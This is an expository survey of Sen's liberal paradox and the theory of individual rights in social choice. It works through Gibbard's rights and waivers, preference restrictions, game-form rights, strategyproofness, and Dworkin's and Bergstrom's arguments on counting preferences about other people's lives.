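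Gibbard's first version of rights is never coherent when at least two people have a choice to make. If two people have two options each and everything else is fixed, the four states form a square. Each side joins two states that differ in only one person's world. The sides belong alternately to the first and second person, so the square is a critical loop.

| | Second wears white | Second wears blue |
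|---|---|---|
| First wears white | (w, w) | (w, b) |
| First wears blue | (b, w) | (b, b) |

Removing one of the rights would break the cycle. For example, the conformist might be decisive over her shirt when the other person wears white but not when he wears blue. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura see no clear reason why she should have one of these rights without the other, since both concern only the colour of her shirt.

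The full product therefore does not guarantee that private spheres stay apart. Sen's two readers had coherent rights only because they shared one copy of the novel. A second copy lets both of them read it, which makes all four combinations possible and creates a cycle. In the shirt case, each person changes only his or her own clothes, but the conflict arises because each person's preference about his or her own shirt depends on what the other is wearing.

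### Protecting only unconditional preferences

Gibbard's second version of a right is weaker because it protects only unconditional preferences, meaning those that do not vary with other people's worlds or with public matters.

Such rights can never produce a cycle by themselves. Suppose there were one, in which each state beats the next because of somebody's unconditional preference. One such person's entry changes only at the steps that depend on her own preference, and each time it changes to an option she likes less. Because her preferences do not depend on the surroundings, they all belong to one ranking of her options, even if the surroundings differ between steps. Her entry therefore keeps getting worse, yet it must be the same again when the cycle returns to its start, which is impossible.

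Gibbard's second version is consistent, but it protects neither the conformist nor the non-conformist, because both have conditional preferences. Society may dress them in any of the four ways. Many people consider what others will be wearing when they choose their clothes, and this version would give them no right to their own choice.

### Two bedrooms

Even these weaker rights conflict with the Pareto principle. In Gibbard's example, as Suzumura presents it, two men, A and B, each have a bedroom whose walls can be white or yellow. Write (w, y) for the state in which A's walls are white and B's are yellow. Their rankings are

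A: (w, w), (y, w), (w, y), (y, y)

B: (y, y), (y, w), (w, y), (w, w)

A wants white walls in his own room whatever B has, and B wants yellow in his whatever A has. Both preferences are unconditional, so both men have protection. A's rights exclude (y, w) and (y, y), and B's rights exclude (y, w) and (w, w). That leaves only (w, y), in which each man has the colour he wants. But both men prefer (y, w) to (w, y), so the Pareto principle excludes (w, y) as well, and no outcome is left.

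A wants B's bedroom walls to be white, B wants A's to be yellow, and each man cares more about the other's room than about his own. Each would therefore accept a colour he dislikes in his own room if the other's room were painted the colour he wants. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by choosing the colour he prefers for his own room whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

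Few unconditional preferences are this strong. For a man who wants white walls, six of the 24 rankings without ties are unconditional, and only one of the six puts both men having the wrong colour above both having the right one. If all such rankings were equally likely, two people with unconditional preferences would both have preferences this strong one time in 36.

Suzumura proves that the conflict remains under a slightly weaker unanimity rule, which lets society choose a state that everyone likes less than another available one only if it also chooses the other. In the bedroom case, society could then choose (w, y) only together with (y, w), but the men's rights exclude (y, w).

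### Waiving a right

Gibbard's solution was a third version, in which rights can lapse. A person's right to one state over another lapses if using it would let others, through their own rights or a unanimous preference, bring about something she likes no better than what she was trying to avoid.

Suppose society is about to choose (y, w). A could insist on white walls, which would give (w, w). B would then use his own right to move to (w, y), which A likes less than (y, w), so A's right to avoid (y, w) lapses. If B insisted on yellow walls to get (y, y), A would move to (w, y), which B also likes less than (y, w), so B's right lapses too. A's right to avoid (y, y) and B's right to avoid (w, w) still hold, so those outcomes are excluded. The Pareto principle excludes (w, y), because both men prefer (y, w). Society therefore chooses (y, w), which gives each man the wall colour he dislikes.

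Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind exists for every profile and always satisfies the Pareto principle. He appealed to a libertarian tradition of free contract, which lets people trade away their rights. Suzumura finds the outcome hard to accept, and asks why anyone should have to live with a bedroom colour that he unconditionally dislikes. He would instead apply the conditional Pareto rule, under which one man holds back his preference about the other's walls, and society chooses (w, y). He acknowledges the tradition of free contract but doesn't think it makes his answer less reasonable here.

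Suzumura's objection would be weaker if the men had agreed to the swap, because a liberal would then have little reason to stop them from painting. But Gibbard's rule requires no agreement. It assigns the colours on the grounds that, given the two rankings, each man would be unwise to use his right. Someone who values contracts because people consent to them could therefore share Suzumura's objection. However, Suzumura's answer leaves the two men with an outcome that both would gladly exchange for another.

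The waiving rule can also settle the shirt case. Two of the four rights lapse and the other two exclude (b, b) and (w, b), so society may choose either (w, w) or (b, w). The economist Jerry Kelly argued that a person should lose a right only if using it would leave her worse off, not if it would leave her equally well off. Suzumura proved that this seemingly minor change brings back the original contradiction.

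His proof uses a profile that amounts to the shirt case with ties. The conformist ranks (w, w) first and (b, b) second, and is indifferent between (b, w) and (w, b). The non-conformist ranks (b, w) first and (w, b) second, and is indifferent between (w, w) and (b, b). If the conformist insists on (w, w) in place of (b, w), the non-conformist will respond by moving to (w, b), which the conformist likes no better than (b, w). Her right therefore lapses under Gibbard's rule. Under Kelly's rule she keeps it, and both people keep their rights in every other comparison, so the four rights again rule out all four states. Suzumura agrees with Gibbard on this point, because working out how others will react takes effort, which is wasted if there is nothing to gain.

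Kelly proposed another amendment, under which a person keeps a right if she could use another right to repair the damage. Suzumura tried to save this idea by protecting only people whose preferences are unconditional. With three or more people, this version still conflicts with the weaker unanimity rule.

Using the theory of metagames, which Nigel Howard developed in the 1960s, Suzumura also considered what happens if each person can predict how the other will respond, including the other's own predictions. In the bedroom case, the two outcomes acceptable to both men are then (w, y) and (y, w), of which only (y, w) is compatible with the Pareto principle. But if the conformist cares only about matching and the non-conformist only about differing, no outcome is acceptable to both. Foresight can therefore resolve a conflict between people's rights and unanimity, but not a conflict between the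 rights themselves.

### Edwin, Angelina and the judge

*Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni 1976) raises two other difficulties with waiving. One is that the choice can change when society loses an option that it was not going to choose. In the bedroom case, suppose that a building regulation forbids (w, y), which society had rejected anyway. If A insists on white walls, B now cannot respond, so A's right no longer lapses and it excludes (y, w). B's right also excludes (y, w), for the same reason. Society now has to choose between (w, w) and (y, y), although nobody's preferences have changed. Karni concludes that if the chosen states are supposed to be the just ones, justice then depends on which other states are available. A defender of waiving could answer that the value of a right depends on what other people can do in return, so it is not surprising that the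 outcome does too.

The other difficulty is that people can gain by misreporting what they want. In an example that Karni takes from Gibbard, Angelina would like to marry Edwin. There are three possible outcomes: both stay single, Edwin marries Angelina, or the judge marries Angelina and Edwin stays single. Their true rankings are

Edwin: both single, Edwin marries her, the judge marries her

Angelina: Edwin marries her, both single, the judge marries her

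Any other people agree with Angelina. Edwin has the right to stay single rather than marry Angelina, and she has the right to marry the judge. If both are truthful, Edwin uses his right and both stay single, because Angelina would not go to the judge.

Suppose Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. Judging by her stated preferences, she will marry the judge if Edwin uses his right, which he would like even less than marrying her himself. Under the rule, his right therefore lapses, and Angelina gets the husband she wanted. Edwin can pretend too, by claiming that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. His right then stands, and unless one of them backs down, Angelina marries the judge, the last choice of both. Karni points out that the outcome now depends on their characters, what they know and how they negotiate. Whether it is just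 then depends on what one thinks of a social choice reached by threats, counter-threats and cheating.

This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to protect private life, since it rewards people for making the threat that defeats someone else's right. Threats are less useful against a right that doesn't lapse, but in the shirt case, rights that never lapse contradict each other.

### Which preferences keep the spheres apart

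Some theorists concluded that the rights were acceptable and that the problem was the assumption that people could have any preferences whatsoever. On this view, private spheres are independent when people's preferences do not interlock, and theorists should specify exactly what that requires. Mori lists three works that restrict preferences in this way: Hammond (1982), Igersheim (2013), and Dougherty and Edward (2022).

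The most demanding restriction is that preferences are privately oriented, meaning that nobody minds what happens in anyone else's sphere (self-regarding utility). Hammond's 1995 conclusion about rights in general has this form. The restriction removes both conflicts, because the conformist could not want to match anybody and A could not want B's walls to be white. If A and B each cared only about their own room, both would prefer (w, y) to (y, w), so there would be no unanimous preference for the swap.

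Igersheim (2013), in *Invoking a Cartesian product structure on social states*, applied this structure to Gibbard's and Sen's conflicts to look for new ways to resolve them. Dougherty and Edward describe the restriction as prohibiting invasive preferences, which concern someone else's sphere, only where they interfere with a right. This is less sweeping than requiring indifference. A could presumably still prefer that B have white walls, as long as the preference did not interfere with B's right to yellow ones.

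Dougherty and Edward distinguished a weaker and a stronger form of unconditional preference. Under the weaker form, rights produce no cycle provided society does without the Pareto principle, as in the bedroom case. Under the stronger form, a person's preference about her own private features is independent of everything else in the state. Rights then produce no cycles with or without the Pareto principle, and some social choice rule meets all the conditions.

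For example, Prude does not want to read the single copy of the novel. Under the weaker condition, he prefers "nobody reads" to "Prude reads". Under the stronger condition, he must also prefer "Lewd reads" to "Prude reads", since he does not read the book in either "nobody reads" or "Lewd reads". He can still have a view about whether Lewd should read it, but this view can only break ties between states that are equally good for him in his own sphere.

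That is enough to save the Pareto principle. Suppose everyone has a favourite option in her own sphere, and let r be the state in which everyone gets her favourite, with public matters held fixed. In any other state, at least one person has something she likes less in her own sphere, and because she puts that sphere first, she prefers r. So there is no state that everyone prefers to r, and society can choose r without violating anyone's rights or a unanimous preference. In the bedroom case r is (w, y), and neither man would now give it up for the swap.

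Of the 24 rankings without ties, twelve are unconditional and eight put the person's own option first. None is self-regarding, since self-regarding rankings always contain ties. By this count, the stronger condition excludes far fewer people than Hammond's. *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023) explains how the stronger condition is logically related to a similar property called self-supporting preferences, which provided a way to avoid Sen's theorem as early as 1981.

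But the stronger condition is much less plausible when public matters also vary. If your preference for pink walls over white holds whatever else differs, you prefer pink walls in a town whose hospital has closed to white walls in one whose hospital is open, and few people care that much about paint. The condition seems reasonable for matters central to someone's life, such as her religion, but for trivial matters only if nothing important is at stake elsewhere.

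### When Mill's principle and unanimity agree

A related result concerns Mill's principle that people may act as they please unless they damage others' interests. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, asks when this principle permits the same changes as a unanimity rule. He distinguishes what a person prefers from her objective interest, meaning how well off she is by some measure that doesn't simply record her preferences. On his reading of Mill, a group may make a change if no member prefers the old state, at least one member strictly prefers the new one, and the change doesn't lower the interest of anyone outside the group. When the group is everybody, such a change is a unanimous improvement, so Mill's principle permits everything that unanimity permits.

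Mill thought it permits more, because a neighbour may dislike what you do even if it doesn't harm his interests. Green shows that, under certain assumptions about preferences, it permits exactly the same changes. One assumption is that people's preferences are based on interests, their own and perhaps other people's. Another, which economists call nonpaternalism, is that if a change doesn't harm your own interests and nobody else objects to it, you don't object either.

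Green shows that, on his assumptions, when there are two people, each person's value can be written as a positive multiple of her own interest plus a non-negative multiple of the other's value. Suppose Aditi's mother has a value equal to her own interest plus 0.4 times Aditi's value. If the walk to the ice cream shop raises Aditi's value from 0 to 5 without changing her mother's interest, the mother's value rises by 2. She approves of the walk, so Mill's principle and unanimity both permit it. The worried mother, whose value falls by 2, violates nonpaternalism, because the walk does her interest no harm and Aditi wants to go. If the worry instead counts as damage to the mother's interest, nonpaternalism doesn't require her to approve, and Mill's principle no longer lets Aditi decide alone to go.

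Green needs several further assumptions. One is that interests have a product structure, so that different people's interests can be at any combination of levels. He calls this assumption inordinately strong and regards it as a technical convenience. Another is that the trade-offs a person makes between the interests of any group's members do not depend on how people outside the group are doing. This excludes a kind of envy in which someone likes to see others gain a little while they are poorer than he is and lose a little when they are richer.

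People must also agree on how much one change benefits a person compared with another. If someone's interest depends only on whether she lives in a hovel, a cottage, a mansion or a palace, everybody must agree on whether moving from the hovel to the cottage benefits her more than moving from the mansion to the palace. They may still disagree about how much her interest should weigh against their own. Together, the assumptions rule out malevolence, so nobody prefers a change that damages some people's interests and improves no one's.

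When interests lack this structure, the two principles can give completely different results. In Green's example there are four people, and each state is a number. Two of them prefer higher numbers, although lower ones serve their interests, and the other two prefer lower numbers, although higher ones serve theirs. There is no unanimous preference between any two states. But Mill's principle permits every move, up or down, because neither pair damages the other's interests by moving in the direction it prefers. The principle therefore gives society no guidance in this case.

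### Whether people have such preferences

The obvious objection to all these restrictions is that people care about each other's lives and don't always defer to each other's wishes. Parents, neighbours and voters often put their own judgement of what is good for someone above that person's. Mori cites experimental work by Jacobsson and colleagues (2007), who found that people prefer to give others a health treatment rather than cash. This goes against nonpaternalism if the recipients would rather have the cash, because the donor is then overriding their view of what is good for them.

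Conflicts don't become rarer in a large society either. In numerical computations, Dougherty and Edward found in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox* that the probability of a conflict between rights, the Pareto principle and a ranking without cycles rises with the number of people and with the number of protected pairs. In their 2022 work, they add that under a mild independence assumption, which rules out no ranking, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of non-private features grows. Each additional public question multiplies the settings in which people's preferences could clash.

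These calculations concern hypothetical populations, so they can't show how often actual people clash. Real preferences follow patterns, some of which make clashes less likely. For example, most people have a settled preference about which side they sleep on, and their neighbours have none. A defender of the restrictions can say that they are meant to identify matters that a society can safely leave to each person, not to describe everyone's preferences, and that the list of such matters may be long.

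However, this defence works best where rights are least needed. Sen's reply to Hillinger and Lapham applies here too, because people need protection when others object to how they live, and preferences are most likely to interlock in those cases.

The restrictions also make one person's right depend on who her neighbours are. Two conformists can both be decisive over their own shirts without contradiction. If a non-conformist replaces one of them, the same rights become inconsistent, although the remaining conformist's shirts and wishes have not changed.

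## The view that a right is control over one's own part of the outcome

A person's rights can depend on her neighbours' tastes in this way only if having a right means that society must follow her preferences between whole social states. Nozick rejected that view of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His example was a right to choose whether to live in New York or in Massachusetts. Once he chooses Massachusetts, the social states in which he lives in New York are excluded, so society never has to rank them. "The exercise of these rights fixes some features of the world," he wrote, in a passage that Suzumura quotes. Society then chooses within those limits, "if there are any choices left to make".

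The color of your walls, pink or white, and the ten public questions give 2,048 possible states. When you paint your walls pink, you rule out the 1,024 states in which they are white, and society chooses among the rest by settling the ten questions. Nozick's version of a right requires only that you act, so nobody has to know what you prefer, whereas Gibbard's first version would have society consult your ranking of the states.

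Nozick also held that rights are co-possible, meaning that everyone can exercise their rights at once, however the others exercise theirs. This is true when the full product holds and each right covers only the holder's own world. If every person fixes her own world, exactly one combination of personal worlds remains, and public matters can still be settled in any way. At least one state is therefore always left, whereas Gibbard's rights could exclude every state.

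With one copy of the novel, co-possibility fails, because there is no possible state in which Prude and Lewd both read it. Pattanaik and Xu treat that case as an allocation problem, in which a planner must assign one object to one of two people. A follower of Nozick would presumably say that each man has a right to read only a book he owns. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, compared several approaches to rights and suggested that rights are not compossible (their spelling). But rights are compatible when society has defined them to be, for example through rules about who owns which book.

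### From sets of states to strategies

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors formalized the idea in 1981. In his theory, as described in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010), a set of states is a right of a group if the law entitles the group to have the final state lie in that set. The group can be a single person. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) describes the right to choose one's own shirt in this way. The first person can confine the outcome to {(w, w), (w, b)} by wearing white, or to {(b, w), (b, b)} by wearing blue. The second can confine it to {(w, w), (b, w)} or to {(w, b), (b, b)}. Each of the first person's sets shares exactly one state with each of the second's, so there is always an outcome.

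Sugden suggested in 1985 that theorists represent rights by game forms. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the proposal in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992). A game form consists of

- a set of players,
- a set of strategies for each player,
- a set of possible outcomes, and
- a function that assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies.

Adding the players' preferences turns a game form into a game, but the right does not depend on those preferences. It consists of a list of permitted strategies for each player, the player's freedom to use any of them, and everyone's obligation not to use any others. In the shirt case, each person has two permitted strategies, white and blue, and the function combines the two choices. Neither list includes grabbing the other person's shirt.

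The three economists also use the example of a party, where one person's options depend on what another person has done. The host can invite the guest or not. The guest has two permitted strategies, to go if he is invited or to stay at home whether or not he is invited.

| | Host invites him | Host does not invite him |
|---|---|---|
| Guest would accept | He goes to the party | He stays at home |
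| Guest would decline | He declines and stays at home | He stays at home |

The guest's permitted strategies do not include forcing his way in with a gun. The model could also include this as something he is able to do, with an outcome function that sends him to prison for a while. The full product fails here because no permitted combination puts the guest at the party without an invitation. The game form still works, since host and guest each have something definite to decide.

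The order of moves can change how much power a person has over the outcome. Peleg considers a version of the shirt case in which the second person dresses after seeing what the first is wearing. The shirts and the four outcomes are the same, but the second person can now make sure that the shirts match, or that they differ. A right to choose one's own shirt doesn't include that power, so Peleg does not accept this game form as a representation of the right.

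### Getting dressed in ignorance

In the main argument of the 1992 paper, the conformist and the non-conformist get dressed at the same time, and neither knows anything about the other's preferences or choice. Each follows the maximin principle, choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

If the conformist wears white, the worst outcome for her is that the non-conformist wears blue, her last choice. If she wears blue, the worst is that he wears white, her third choice, so she wears blue. If the non-conformist wears white, the worst outcome for him is that both wear white, his third choice. If he wears blue, the worst is that both wear blue, his last choice, so he wears white. The outcome is (b, w).

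But the conformist prefers (w, w) to (b, w), and the two states differ only in the colour of her shirt. If she is decisive over this pair, society must not end up at (b, w). Nobody interfered with her, though, and she could have worn white. The three economists think very few people would say anyone had violated her right to choose her shirt.

Sen requires each person to be decisive over only one pair, but giving the conformist a different pair would not remove the conflict. According to the paper, for each of the four pairs there are preferences with which two maximin choosers end up at a state that the right forbids. The argument does not depend on maximin either, since the example can be changed to produce the same conflict for any other way of choosing under uncertainty. For instance, if the conformist and the non-conformist each consider only the best that could happen, both wear white,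 and it is the non-conformist who would rather have changed.

Pattanaik and Xu draw a further conclusion from such cases. The same two rankings led to (b, w) when the people were cautious and to (w, w) when they were bold. A social choice rule must assign the same choice whenever the preferences and the available states are the same, but a society that lets people choose their own clothes will sometimes reach different outcomes.

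They trace the conflict to an assumption about consistency. Suppose the conformist's right applied only when the two states in her pair were the only ones available. If the other person owned only a white shirt, and she knew it, she would wear white and get the state she prefers, as the right requires. Sen's condition also protects her preference when other states are available. It requires society's choice between two states to carry over to larger sets of options. That is a reasonable demand on a planner, but a state that results from several people's separate decisions need not satisfy it. Even the weaker right can fail if she wrongly believes that the other person also owns a blue shirt, because she might then wear blue to be safe.

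Sen meant his condition to state only part of what having a right involves, so leaving something out is no objection to it. The shirt example is more damaging, because the right seems intact while the condition fails. Even if the conformist's problem is ignorance, having society give people what they would choose if they were well informed would not help these two, because whatever they wear, one of them would rather have worn the other colour.

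### Power over combinations

The paper's other main point concerns the larger rights that Gibbard proposed. Suppose that the conformist is decisive over her shirt both when the other person wears white and when he wears blue. Given her ranking, society then cannot choose (b, w) or (w, b), so she can ensure that the shirts match.

No one who speaks of a right to choose a shirt means this. By wearing white she can rule out the two states in which she wears blue, and by wearing blue she can rule out the two in which she wears white. To rule out the two mismatches, she would also have to control the other person's shirt, or choose her own after seeing his. Gibbard's rights therefore give her the advantage of Peleg's second mover, and they give the non-conformist the same advantage over her. These rights contradict each other because each person would need to move last.

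A referee of the 1992 paper suggested that people might claim a right to conform or a right to be different. The three economists reply that someone who claims a right to be different in her dress usually means that she has no duty to dress like everybody else and that nobody may penalise her for standing out, not that she is guaranteed to be different. If she tries to be different and fails, one may regret her lack of foresight, but her right is intact.

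Gibbard's contradiction does not arise when rights are game forms, because every combination of permitted strategies leads to some outcome. But the participants may never settle on one. Peleg proves that no game form giving the conformist and the non-conformist exactly the powers of the shirt right has a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither person wants to change strategy while the other's stays the same. Suppose an equilibrium led to (w, w). The conformist cannot force a match, so the non-conformist must have some reply to her strategy that produces a mismatch. He prefers any mismatch to any match, so he would switch. The same reasoning excludes the other three states, with the roles exchanged for the two mismatches. As remedies, Peleg proposes that the players choose at random or that society amend its constitution.

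On this view, independence means that each person can set her own part of the outcome whatever the others do. She may not like the result, even within her own sphere, and her choice may leave others worse off. Aditi can walk to the ice cream shop or stay at home, so she is fully independent even though her mother loses 2 when she goes. But the view works for any preferences. If a non-conformist moves in next door, for example, the remaining conformist still has two shirts and may wear either.

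### Rules that reward honest answers

Society could also ask everyone for a ranking of the states and choose on the basis of the answers. People may then lie, as Angelina and Edwin did under Gibbard's waiving rule. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, studied such rules for sets of states that form a product. (This Sen is Arunava Sen, not Amartya.)

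Their theorem assumes that people's preferences are strict (without ties) and separable. Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, define a separable preference as one built on a fixed ranking of the options in each component. If one state has the better option in every component where it differs from another, the person prefers it. This is a stronger condition than having an unconditional preference about one's own life, because a person's views about every other component must be unconditional too. In the shirt case, eight of the 24 strict rankings are separable. The worried mother and the two men with bedrooms to paint have separable preferences, but the conformist does not.

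Le Breton and Sen prove that any strategyproof rule that must also handle a rich enough variety of such preferences is decomposable, meaning that society decides each component using only preferences about that component. Each person's private life could then have its own procedure, separate from public matters and from other people's private lives.

But decomposability doesn't determine who decides each component. Three people with separable preferences could choose each person's shirt by majority vote, and none would gain by lying. A dictator who chose everyone's shirt would have no reason to lie either. Le Breton and Sen also characterise the libertarian rule, under which every person dictates her own component. Mori summarises their result as showing that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is libertarian. The majority vote example shows that this equivalence must depend on more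 than separable preferences.

Conversely, if your preference about your own component is unconditional and society gives you whatever you name there, lying can only get you something you like less. This no longer holds when preferences are conditional. Suppose society gives each person the shirt they wear in their favourite state. The conformist's favourite is (w, w) and the non-conformist's is (b, w), so both get white. The non-conformist would have done better to name a favourite in which he wears blue, since he prefers (w, b) to (w, w).

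Le Breton and Sen also show that the preferences can be widened only as far as tops-separable ones. A person with such preferences wants each component to be as it is in her favourite state, whatever the others are like, but her ranking of the less favoured options may depend on the other components. For any larger class, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships. Chatterji and Zeng later identified the classes of preferences for which every strategyproof rule splits into strategyproof rules for the separate components, and any such component rules combine into a strategyproof rule. In their example, a sports complex and a shopping mall are to be built along a railway, and a resident's ranking of some sites for one facility can depend on the site of the other. She still always prefers her favourite site for a facility to any other, so the conformist remains outside these classes.

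Truthful reporting does not guarantee unanimity, because the two men with bedrooms can both report truthfully, each dictate his own walls, and still both want the swap.

### Rights that leave the holder nothing to do

Sen argued in the 1980s against treating rights purely as control. A Hindu man may have a right to a Hindu cremation, and it seems to belong to his private sphere, but he can't exercise it himself because he will be dead. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accept the example and answer that another person can act for him, as he would have chosen. This seems right, but it brings preferences back in, because the relative who arranges the funeral has to ask what the dead man would have wanted, which is what Sen's approach was designed to capture.

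The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished active rights, which give the holder power to do something, from passive rights, which only place obligations on others. The right to criticise the government is active, while the right not to be arrested without a proper warrant is passive. Sen's condition has difficulty with passive rights because they do not vary with the holder's wishes. The 1992 paper gives the example of a man who longs for martyrdom and would be glad if the state executed him for being a Hindu. The execution would violate his right not to suffer persecution, even though he would have chosen it.

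A game form handles this case by leaving arrest without a warrant, or execution for one's faith, off the state's list of permitted strategies. The holder of the right then needs no strategy, so it would be odd to describe the right as control over his own part of the outcome. Private life requires both kinds of right. Aditi needs to be able to go for a walk, and she needs other people not to lock her in or punish her afterwards.

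The second requirement is hard to state without mentioning motives. Pattanaik and Xu consider a worker who may practise Hinduism or Islam and an employer who may dismiss staff. The worker's freedom of religion forbids only dismissal because of his religion. One solution is to permit or forbid the employer's whole plan instead of each act. The employer has four possible plans: dismiss him whatever his religion, keep him whatever his religion, dismiss him only if he is a Hindu, and dismiss him only if he is a Muslim. Society permits the first two and forbids the others. Pattanaik and Xu point out that this works only because the motive can be inferred from the plan, so motives still matter even though the formal model leaves them out.

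They also doubt that one can tell whether somebody has violated a right without looking at preferences. In their example, a new law lets women go out alone in a society where custom forbade it, and a husband intends to punish his wife if she does. Her payoff is 100 if she stays at home and 10 if she goes out and he punishes her. In one version, her payoff from going out unpunished is 40, so she would stay at home anyway. In the other it is 120, so she stays at home only because of the threat.

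The husband's plan is forbidden in both versions, and in both the wife stays at home. Pattanaik and Xu think that he violates her right only when the threat changes what she does. When she would have stayed at home anyway, they see a potential violation, which makes them uncomfortable. Many people would be stricter and say that a wife whose husband would punish her for going out is not free to go, whether or not she wants to. On the stricter view, the list of permitted strategies is enough to identify violations. On Pattanaik and Xu's view, even if a right is defined without reference to preferences, we may need to know them to tell whether it has been respected.

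### Who writes the list

A game form can describe a society in which Aditi may go out, or one in which her only permitted strategy is to stay at home. The 1992 paper deliberately leaves open how society decides which strategies to permit.

Peleg treats the lists as the result of past politics. The legislature or a referendum determines the constitution in force at any given time, and the members of society can change it by the same means. Pattanaik and Suzumura later proposed that people rank pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the system of rights that produced it. Society would combine these rankings and adopt the system of rights that comes out best. Suzumura illustrates why the system matters with a father dividing a cake among three children. He can cut it into three equal pieces himself or let the children discuss how to divide it. If the children settle on equal pieces, the outcome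 is the same, but they have a say only in the second case.

This answer is principled, but it readmits other people's preferences about your private choices, which Nozick had excluded. Under his view, your neighbours' opinions of your walls never count, because you settle the colour before society chooses anything. If society selects the system of rights by consulting everyone, a nosey majority can object at that stage to your having the choice.

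### The clash with unanimity remains

Nozick's view avoids Gibbard's contradiction but not Sen's conflict with the Pareto principle. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believed that this conflict "persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights". For example, if Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the novel, their free choices lead to one outcome even though both would prefer a different one.

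Peleg gives a general result, which he derives from work by Rajat Deb, Pattanaik and Laura Razzolini. A person can veto a state if she has a strategy that guarantees society will not end up there. If two people can veto the same state, then for some preferences there is an equilibrium whose outcome everyone likes less than some other outcome. Suppose everybody likes the vetoed state best and is indifferent among all the rest, and both people use their vetoes. Neither can bring about that state by dropping her veto alone, so neither has a reason to change.

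In a full product, anyone with at least two options can veto every state by choosing something other than what she has in it. Independent control therefore always leaves room for this kind of failure, though it can be fairly harmless. If two people want to be in white together and don't care otherwise, they may both end up in blue, but either could change first without losing anything. Prude and Lewd are worse off, because each would lose by moving first.

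Choosing the system of rights by consent does not remove the conflict either. Suzumura imagines two people who may each read a certain book. Their society could either allow freedom of religion or choose a common religion. One person cares only about outcomes, and the other cares above all that people choose their own faith. Both prefer the system with religious freedom. Under it, the first person reads the book and the second does not. Both would prefer the reverse, but each has reason to use their rights in a way that prevents it.

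Subramanian tried to combine Nozick's idea with the older framework in *A Sort of Paretian Liberalism*, published in 2006 and reissued in 2021. The proposal extends the social choice function to take not only a profile of preferences but also the option each person names for her own personal matter and whether she waives her right. A version of Sen's impossibility reappears in this framework. But Subramanian also offers another, ethically plausible reading of what it means to be a liberal who respects unanimity, and shows that it is consistent.

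A referee objected that the three inputs could conflict. Suppose two people share the same ranking of how they might sleep, from best to worst: both on their stomachs, only the first on his stomach, only the second on his stomach, and both on their backs. Each nonetheless names sleeping on his back as his personal choice. Their waivers do not release society from those choices, so it has to select the state that both like least. Subramanian replies that the two people are eccentric, and that a rule for every possible profile is supposed to allow eccentricity. Nozick could say the same, since on his view a man who chooses to sleep on his back has settled how he sleeps, whatever he would rather have done. The referee's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that people could gain by misstating their preferences, the options they name or the rights they waive. Subramanian acknowledges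 this problem without trying to solve it.

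## The view that preferences about other people's lives should not count

In the Prude and Lewd example, each man's right to decide his own reading conflicts with the Pareto principle because his opinion about the other's reading counts as much as his opinion about his own. Under the conditional Pareto rule, a person may ask society to disregard his opinions about other people's choices. Under a broader proposal, society should disregard them even without that person's consent.

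The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a version of this proposal in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he distinguished personal preferences, about what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that because people have a right to equal consideration and respect when society assigns goods and opportunities, their personal preferences should count, but that counting their external ones as well would be "double counting".

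Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last available allotment, and each would gain 5 from it. Two neighbours who are fond of Ann would each gain 1 if she got it. Adding up all the gains gives 7 for Ann and 5 for Ben, so Ann gets the allotment because people like her. If society ignores the neighbours' wishes, the two claims are equal. The same policy would exclude the wishes of neighbours who would rather not see somebody of Ben's religion on the allotments.

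Personal preferences that rest on external ones are harder to classify, and Chang treats them as a separate problem. A man who wants a plot far from Ben's may simply have a taste about his own surroundings, or he may have that taste only because of what he thinks of Ben.

### Counting a benefit twice

Economists faced the same question when they tried to put a money value on public projects. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, introduces it with an example. Alice and Bob live together and can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month, with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and, being fond of the other, $50 for the other's room. The benefits total $300 with the $50s and $200 without them, so the larger flat is worth the extra rent only if the $50s are counted.

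Suppose they move and split the rent. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and so loses $25. If each cares half as much about the other's gains and losses as about their own, moving leaves each of them $37.50 worse off. The total of $300 is misleading because it includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's new lounge but not her regret about his rent.

In 1993 the economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* that the right measure of benefits is the sum of people's private valuations. If Alice cares about Bob's consumption, an analysis that includes her concern counts his consumption twice. The economist Michael Hanemann objected that a valuation based on altruism is as legitimate as any other.

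Bergstrom's own results partly support each side. He considers pure altruism, in which one person's sympathy for another agrees with the other's own view of how well she is doing. If the private valuations of a project add up to more than its cost, there is a way to share the cost that makes some people better off and nobody worse off, altruism included. But some projects fail this test and would still please everyone. Suppose that only a lounge is on offer, for $110 a month. It is worth $100 to Bob, and Alice would pay up to $120 to see him have something worth that much to him. The private values total only $100, so the test rejects the lounge. Yet if Alice pays the whole rent, she prefers the result, and so does Bob unless her expense bothers him nearly as much as it would bother her. (A gift of $100 in cash would please them both even more.)

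The double-counting argument also applies only to concern that agrees with the other person's wishes. When Lewd wants Prude to read a book that Prude can't stand, his wish doesn't duplicate any of Prude's. The economist Michael Jones-Lee studied people who care about others' safety but not about their happiness in general. Bergstrom reports that the appropriate measure of benefits in that case lies between the private and the full valuations. Anyone who wants to exclude meddlesome preferences therefore needs a different argument.

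In practice, economists usually leave out every kind of concern for others by assuming that people care only about themselves. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes this convention and notes that experimental economists have found plenty of evidence against it. Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness reviewed that evidence and concluded that it "does not make much sense" to compute optimal policies as if each person cared only about their own consumption. A defender of the convention has to show that society should ignore some of what people want.

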